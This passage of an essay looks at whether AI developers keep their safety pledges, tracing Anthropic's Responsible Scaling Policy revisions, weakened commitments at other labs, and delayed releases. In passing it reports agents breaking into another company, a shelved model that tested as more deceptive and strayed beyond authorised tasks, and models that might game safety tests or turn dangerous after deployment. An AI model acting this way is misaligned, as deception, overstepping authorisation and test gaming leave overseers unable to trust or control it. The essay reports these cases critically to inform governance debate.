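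The timing looks bad, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Yet in the same month OpenAI paused some training and accepted a large computing bill for monitoring. A company can close a safety team while spending more on safety, so the number of named teams is a poor measure of its effort. But when a team closes and several departments share the duty to test for catastrophic risks, outsiders have a harder time finding out who decided that a model was safe enough.

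### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, 2023. It resembles the rules for biological laboratories, which require stronger containment for more dangerous germs. Anthropic sets capability thresholds, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one needs the protections of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). In version 1.0, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

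This was a safety-first rule in the strict sense, since it made safety a condition of further building. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy on its website:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Original commitment |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; threshold for automating AI research split in two |
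| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; says Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |
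| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised AI research threshold; fewer staff have to receive the full risk reports |

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out standard techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. Tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale made a model dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking.

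Few companies publish a list of their own lapses, and these lapses were small. But Anthropic responded to missing a three-month testing deadline partly by extending it to six months. It argued that rushing tests makes them worse, which is plausible but would also be a convenient argument for a company that found its own rules burdensome.

Version 2.2 raises a similar doubt. Anthropic called it a minor revision, but it relaxed a security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. However, Anthropic did more than it had promised in one respect, because it applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

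On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company wanted. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the duty to pause regardless of what rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises to hold back its models where necessary, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". In the institute's summary, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so one company that takes strong precautions whatever its rivals do might make things worse.

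Gan's results partly support this argument, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the new version does not require a pause in that case. It also lets Anthropic decide whether its lead is "significant". If leads last only a few months, as Bostrom thinks, the commitment can require a delay of a few months at most.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, judges the change more favorably. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow. GovAI values the new roadmaps and risk reports, although these rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

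Anthropic changed its original rule before the rule was tested, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its promise. There is no public case of Anthropic pausing a training run because of that rule.

### The same retreat elsewhere

Other companies had already weakened similar promises, or soon did. The Future of Life Institute compares the wording of successive versions:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
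|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified safeguards; it may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | First "may involve" a hold, then no commitment |
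| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" |

The institute's reviewers noticed that all the leading developers now excuse themselves from strict rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can therefore relax theirs too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

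### When caution delayed a release

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in July that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it’s demonstrably unsafe to do so". At least two decisions in 2026 contradicted this.

In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't confirm that it was better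 at finding them in practice.

Anthropic gave up sales because of the restriction, at least for a while. On June 9, after a delay of about two months, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction didn't slow capability research, because Anthropic could keep using its strongest models internally.

Within days of the June release, the US Commerce Department issued a temporary order requiring Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic had decided that its safeguards were good enough, but the department disagreed and had the power to act. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar request to OpenAI, which first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners so that the government could assess it, then released it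 publicly on July 9.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

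This is the clearest public case of a developer holding back a finished model because of how it behaved. OpenAI did so while preparing to sell shares, when investors would have welcomed a new model, though it lost only about a month. Because OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixed the fault, trained a model that was better at passing the tests, or accepted a lower score.

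### What makes a promise last

A company has a reason to keep a safety promise if

$$C < B + qL,$$

where $C$ is the cost of keeping it, $B$ is what the company itself gains from the safety measure, $q$ is the probability that outsiders discover a breach, and $L$ is what the company loses if they do. Suppose a promise costs $500 million to keep, brings $100 million in benefits, and would cost the company $1 billion in lost trust or fines if outsiders caught a breach. If they catch one breach in five, the right side is only $300 million, so it pays to break the promise. If an auditor raises the odds to 90 percent, the right side is $1 billion and it pays to keep it.

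A measurable threshold raises $q$, because outsiders can't tell whether a promise has been broken if its terms are undefined. The three-day delay in 2024 came to light because the policy set a deadline in months. The Superalignment pledge had a number but left "secured" undefined and came with no public accounting, so the public learned about the shortfall only when people talked to a reporter.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests tying pledges to an outside measure of capability. Developers would commit a quarter of their compute to safety before their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where some plants spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety. Companies couldn't easily move the threshold, since another organisation maintains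 the index, but they could still broaden what they count as safety. In Gan's model, a bigger safety share lowers the risk much less than a joint slowdown does.

Measurement isn't enough to hold a company to its promises. According to the institute's reviewers, the RSP had the most detailed thresholds of any company's policy, and Anthropic rewrote it anyway. The inequality leaves out this third option, openly replacing a promise. A company that does this avoids the charge of breaking the promise, and it loses little trust if its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automating AI research several times since 2025. Each change may have made the threshold more accurate, but a threshold that the company can move as it gets closer is a weak constraint.

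An outside check works better if the outsider can act on a breach. In 2026, the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5, while the experts who graded Anthropic for the AI Safety Index could only give the company a C+. Anthropic's trustees have a power somewhere between these two, because since April they have been able to request an external review of a risk report, but a critical review doesn't by itself stop a model.

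It also helps if everybody knows who decides. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. The person responsible for a promise needs control over the resources required to keep it. Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, yet they evidently couldn't make the company hand over the chips.

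The cost of waiting and how soon the company would suffer from ignoring the danger seem to explain the outcomes best. If Mythos had helped criminals attack banks in April, Anthropic would have faced the blame within weeks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just after seeing what badly behaved agents could do. In both cases $B$ was large and immediate, and waiting cost a month or two of sales. The original RSP, by contrast, could have required a pause of unlimited length, during which rivals would have caught up.

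The amount of compute OpenAI pledged to Superalignment doesn't fully explain why it didn't deliver. If it had provided the chips in 2023, they would have made up only about a hundredth of its compute two years later. But OpenAI needed its chips immediately, while aligning superintelligence was a problem for later. In 2026, after an actual break-in, it accepted a 20 percent overhead for monitoring.

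If this is right, companies will mostly keep promises that require little sacrifice or that protect them from a danger they can already see. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research will probably last, since it delays that work by only two weeks. Promises are harder to keep when an AI behaves well in every test and becomes dangerous much later, because the company would have to sacrifice a lot before it had seen any harm.

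This is at most a plausible reading of a few cases. The Mythos restriction and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that companies sometimes choose caution. Neither clearly fulfilled a specific earlier promise, so they are not clear evidence that promises bind companies to it.

### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders see only some of these decisions, and probably not a fair sample. A company that finishes its safety tests on time makes no news, and one that drops a dangerous project before announcing it may never mention it, for fear of giving rivals ideas. These gaps in the record would make developers look less careful than they are.

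Other gaps in the public record make the companies look better. If former insiders had stayed silent, OpenAI would still appear to have kept its pledge to the Superalignment team. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own staff had been using the model before outside testers finished their work, so the public might not learn of a problem during that period. Anthropic leaves some material out of its published risk reports, although since July it has had to mark where it does so.

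Employees are in the best position to fill these gaps, but they need a safe way to speak up. Only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy.
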